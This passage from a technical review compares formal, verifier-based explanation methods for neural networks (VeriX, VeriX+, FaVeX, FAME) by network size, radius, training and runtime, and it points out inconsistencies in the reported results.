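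The unknowns in a verifier-optimal explanation do not give such a limit. FAME's attack holds the undecided features fixed, while FaVeX lets them vary, so a feature with a counterexample in FaVeX may still be removable. In the three-input example, x₁ is the only unknown, but the removable feature is x₃, which has a counterexample.

The small loss in FAME's experiments is weak evidence about larger networks. Each of the four networks has only 20 hidden ReLUs, compared with about 230,000 in CNN-7. Boumazouza and colleagues expect the loss to grow with depth. They tried exact refinement on a deeper network for CIFAR-10, but the solver consistently ran out of time or memory, so they could not measure the loss there.

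Even on small networks, using bounds instead of an exact solver can make explanations much larger. In the VeriX experiments, DeepPoly's explanations were over 80 percent larger than the exact solver's on a digit network of the same small size. This figure is not quite comparable to FAME's, because the DeepPoly and exact loops each ran from the beginning and could free different pixels, while FAME's refinement only measures what an exact solver can still remove from a finished explanation. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a loss of less than one percent as typical.

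For CNN-7, the only available limit comes from FaVeX's standard loop, which uses stronger bounds than FAME and also splits into cases. On MNIST, it kept 452 pixels and found no counterexample for any of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether nearly all of them are necessary or most are superfluous.

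## Network sizes reached from 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and December 2025, the networks in these experiments grew from 20 hidden units to about 230,000 ReLUs, mostly because researchers stopped requiring explanations to be minimal. The image classifiers below for which researchers computed minimal explanations have at most 100 ReLUs.

In the table, "minimal*" means minimal unless the solver left a query undecided. Parameter counts marked ≈ are estimated from the layer sizes, and a dash means no figure is listed.

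| Year | Experiment | Features | ReLUs | Parameters | Training | ε | Time | Hardware | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ignatiev and colleagues, pairs of digits | 784 | 15 or 20 | ≈12,000–16,000 | ordinary | none | 53 s | CPU | minimal |
| 2022 | VeriX, MNIST | 784 | 20 | ≈8,000 | ordinary | 0.05 | 175 s | CPU | minimal* |
| 2022 | VeriX with DeepPoly, GTSRB | 1,024 | 106,416 | – | – | – | under 2.5 h | – | sufficient |
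| 2023 | Huang and Marques-Silva, ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | – | ordinary | 0.05 or 0.1 | 2 s to 5 h | CPU | minimal* |
| 2024 | Izza and colleagues, GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 20 | ≈4,400 | ordinary | 0.01 | 1,673 s | AMD workstation | minimal* |
| 2024 | VeriX+, same network | 1,024 | 20 | ≈4,400 | ordinary | 0.01 | 251 s | AMD workstation | minimal* |
| 2025 | Bassan and colleagues, MNIST | 784 | none (sigmoids) | – | – | 0.01 | 122 s | – | sufficient |
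| 2025 | FaVeX, FC-50x2, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 100 | 157,000 | ordinary, small weights | 2/255 | 14 s | one GPU | minimal* |
| 2025 | FaVeX, CNN-7, MNIST | 784 | 230,000 | 17.2 million | certified, 0.2 | 0.25 | 74 min | one GPU | sufficient |
| 2025 | FaVeX, CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 230,000 | 17.2 million | certified, 2/255 | 16/255 | 109 min | one GPU | sufficient |
| 2026 | VeriX+, taxiing transformer | pixels | – | – | – | 0.01 | 378 s | AMD workstation | minimal* |
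| 2026 | VeriX+, film review transformer | over 500 words | – | – | – | 0.05 | 37 s | AMD workstation | minimal* |
| 2026 | FAME, GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 20 | ≈4,400 | ordinary | 0.01 | 7 s | Apple M2 Pro | minimal relative to CROWN |
| 2026 | FAME, ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | ≈6,200 | ≈112,000 | adversarial, 2/255 | 2/255 | 32 min | A100 GPU | sufficient |

The row for Izza and colleagues comes from a comparison that Wu and colleagues ran on their own networks. For CNN-7, the sets should also be close to minimal relative to the verifier, although the proof has a gap.

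Rows from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. Wu and colleagues report that VeriX+ kept 179.5 pixels on average on a fully connected digit network at ε = 0.05. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 280.2 for VeriX+ at the same radius, on what they describe as the same network. The teams may have used different images or solver settings. The second average is 56% higher than the first, a larger difference than most of the improvements that either paper reports on digits.

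### How far minimal reasons reach

De Palma and colleagues write that earlier work could compute minimal explanations for classifiers with 20 to 60 ReLUs. This is fair for the image classifiers, although most explanations of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, were also minimal.

FaVeX raised the figure for images to 100 ReLUs with FC-50x2. The next network in its experiments, CNN-3, has 24,600 ReLUs, and the standard deletion loop found no counterexamples on it. Computing minimal explanations with this verifier stopped being practical somewhere between these two sizes, but the experiments include no network in between.

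If an explanation only has to be sufficient, the growth since 2022 looks much smaller. CNN-7 has only about twice as many ReLUs as the traffic-sign network that VeriX explained with DeepPoly. Its count of 230,000 is also for 32-by-32 images, and the same convolutional layers would have roughly a quarter fewer ReLUs on 28-by-28 digits.

### FAME on a residual network

The four networks in the main experiments on FAME have 20 ReLUs each, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the method as scaling to large networks. Their evidence for larger networks is in an appendix, where they apply FAME to ResNet-2B, a small residual network from a competition for verification tools. In a residual network, some layers have a bypass that adds their input to their output.

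ResNet-2B has two such blocks, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers in total. The appendix gives the shape of each layer but no ReLU count. If each block has one ReLU layer between its convolutions and another after the addition, as is usual, the network has 2,048 + 4 × 1,024 + 100 = 6,244 ReLUs. The network's developers trained it on adversarial examples with ε = 2/255, and FAME used the same radius for the explanations. Each pixel counts as one feature, so freeing it lets all three of its colour values vary.

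Boumazouza and colleagues report these averages for 100 images:

| Configuration | Pixels freed, greedy rule | Pixels freed, MILP solver | Time, greedy rule (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 5.53 | 5.37 | 50.8 |
| Repeated rounds | 476.38 | 477.76 | 1,934.94 |
| Full pipeline | 240.84 | – | – |

One round frees about half a percent of the image on the deep network, compared with well over half on the small convolutional networks. Boumazouza and colleagues explain that CROWN's first bounds are too loose on a deep network. They say the number of free pixels increases to 476 because the bounds are recomputed after each round, once some pixels are free.

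That explanation is plausible, but the individual tests at the end of the algorithm may also have contributed. The appendix uses the label "Algorithm 5" for both the repeated configuration and the procedure that tests pixels one at a time. The running time equals that of about 38 single rounds, which would free only about 210 pixels at 5.5 pixels each. Either later rounds freed many more pixels than the first, or another step freed some of them.

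Another small anomaly is that the greedy rule freed slightly more pixels than the MILP solver in the single-round figures. This should be impossible if both use the same bounds and the solver finds the best group. An error in how the pseudocode checks the limit m can let in one pixel too many, which might explain the difference.

The full pipeline's average is a bigger problem because it falls to 240.84 freed pixels, from 476.38 with the repeated rounds alone. The pipeline adds individual tests to those rounds, and the tests can only free more pixels, so the average cannot fall if the images are the same. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain the drop.

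The two averages may cover different images. The text describes 240.84 as an average "across the full dataset", and it would be close to half of 476.38 if about half the images contributed zero. Or both figures may count kept pixels, so a fall would be expected, but the text calls them freed pixels.

A third possibility, which would matter more, is that the "final safety checks" mentioned in the description of the full pipeline put pixels back. In that case, some of the larger sets had not passed a valid proof. The pseudocode doesn't count pixels freed in earlier rounds, which could produce such sets. The appendix doesn't confirm that this happened, but 240.84 is the safer figure to cite until someone reruns the experiment.

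The reason keeps 548 pixels, or 54 percent of the image, if 476 are free, and 783 pixels, or 76 percent, if only 241 are free. Nobody knows how many of these pixels are necessary, because the exact pipeline ran out of time or memory. Boumazouza and colleagues expect that replacing CROWN with α-CROWN would free more pixels.

They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. The residual connections are new here, but the network has far fewer ReLUs than those VeriX and FaVeX had already explained.

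### Transformers for taxiing and film reviews

The AAAI version of VeriX+ adds experiments on two transformers, networks whose attention layers let every part of the input influence every other part. One estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline, as in the VeriX experiments, using a camera on the right wing. The other classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

The AAAI paper does not give the size of either transformer and refers readers to an extended version for the model structures. The verifier is again Marabou. Each network outputs a single number rather than a score for each class, so an explanation of its output on a review must keep that number on the same side of 0.5.

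Wu and colleagues report these average sizes and times:

| Order and search | Taxiing (pixels) | Taxiing (seconds) | Reviews (words) | Reviews (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX order, one by one | 150.2 | 749.2 | 20.0 | 161.2 |
| VeriX order, groups | 150.2 | 661.6 | 20.0 | 30.6 |
| Order from bounds, groups | 91.2 | 377.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Order from bounds, QuickXplain | 91.0 | 404.6 | 15.0 | 42.3 |

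(The review sizes count tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

For taxiing, the bound-based order made the biggest difference, shrinking the reasons by 39 percent and cutting the time by 43 percent, while group testing alone had saved only 12 percent. For reviews, group testing was about five times as fast as testing words one by one, because nearly all the words could be freed. The bound-based order then made the reasons a quarter smaller but the search slightly slower, perhaps because computing a bound for every word took longer than the queries it saved.

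These averages depend on which reviews Wu and colleagues selected. They used only reviews with more than 500 tokens, which they padded to 1,000. They also left out every review whose explanation had 50 tokens or more, to "focus on meaningful explanations". An average of 15 therefore covers only reviews with explanations shorter than 50 tokens, and they do not report how many reviews they left out for having longer ones.

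The times suggest that the individual queries on the review network were easy. Testing at least 500 tokens one by one took 161 seconds, or at most about a third of a second per token. For comparison, VeriX took about 0.12 seconds per pixel on a digit network with 20 ReLUs. So the result shows that the method can handle a transformer, but not necessarily a large one.

The guarantee for text also depends on how one reads the radius. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a sentence calls a film one of the year's more intelligent children's movies. If "intelligent" and "movies" are kept fixed, the classification stays positive under any small changes to the other words' embeddings. The paper's definition limits the combined Euclidean distance of all these changes to 0.05, but its pseudocode applies the limit to each feature separately. If 500 words each move by 0.05, the combined distance is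 0.05 × √500, or about 1.1, which is 22 times the limit in the definition. Under either reading, the proof covers replacing a word only if the new word's embedding is within 0.05 of the old one.

Minimality is also uncertain, because the paper does not report how often Marabou returned "unknown". Attention layers multiply computed values together and usually apply exponentials. Splitting into on and off cases makes a ReLU linear but not these operations, so unknown answers could be more common than on ReLU networks.

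### What makes a network hard to explain

Only unstable ReLUs make a query hard. De Palma and colleagues write that a query's difficulty depends mainly on how many units act nonlinearly, which can be far fewer than the total.

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the condition for instability is simple. Let v be the neuron's input before the ReLU at the actual image, and let wᵢ be its weight for pixel i. If no pixel reaches the end of its brightness range, the ReLU is unstable exactly when

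|v| < ε·Σ|wᵢ|, where the sum runs over the free pixels.

If a first-layer neuron has v = 2 and a weight of size 0.05 for each of 784 pixels, then freeing every pixel at ε = 0.05 can change v by at most 1.96, so the ReLU is stable. At ε = 0.1, v can change by up to 3.92, and the ReLU becomes unstable. Freeing only half the pixels brings the maximum change back to 1.96, as does training that halves the weights but leaves v unchanged. In later layers, loose bounds can make a stable ReLU look unstable, so the verifier may have to consider cases that never occur.

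A record for network size means little without the radius, because a small enough radius makes almost any network easy. Unless some ReLU's input is exactly zero at the image, shrinking the radius eventually makes every ReLU stable, so the margin becomes linear and CROWN computes its minimum exactly. At a still smaller radius, the empty set is a sufficient explanation.

Training can matter as much as size. The small fully connected networks in the FaVeX experiments have the same layers as those in the VeriX+ experiments, with 20 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues trained theirs with ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, a sum like the one in the condition above. With the order from VeriX+, their average reason for a digit had 72 pixels at ε = 0.1, while Wu and colleagues reported 179.5 pixels at ε = 0.05. For traffic signs, the averages were 357 pixels at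 ε = 0.05 in the FaVeX experiments and 334 at ε = 0.01 in the VeriX+ experiments. The images and verifiers also differed, so training may not account for the whole gap.

A larger network can have smaller explanations. On traffic signs, the explanation size was 287 pixels for FC-50x2 at ε = 0.1 and 352 pixels for FC-10x2, which has a fifth as many ReLUs, at ε = 0.05. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the larger network seems more robust.

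Robust training also explains much of how FaVeX reached CNN-7. From FC-10x2 to CNN-7, the number of ReLUs grows roughly ten-thousandfold, but the time per digit grows only 210-fold, from 21 to 4,447 seconds. Only the convolutional networks were trained this way. A larger radius makes explanations harder to compute, and on photographs De Palma and colleagues explained CNN-7 at eight times the training radius, possibly because a smaller one would have left many images with an empty explanation.

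Explanation size also depends on the input. In the VeriX+ experiments, explanations of correct predictions by the ordinary digit-recognition network averaged 177 pixels for normal images and 466 for images altered by an adversarial attack. For the adversarially trained version of the network, the average for altered images was 299.

The number of features determines how many queries the search may need, but not how hard each query is. The slowest ACAS Xu explanation took nearly an hour per feature on a network with 300 ReLUs, while FaVeX averaged about six seconds per pixel on CNN-7, which has several hundred times as many ReLUs.
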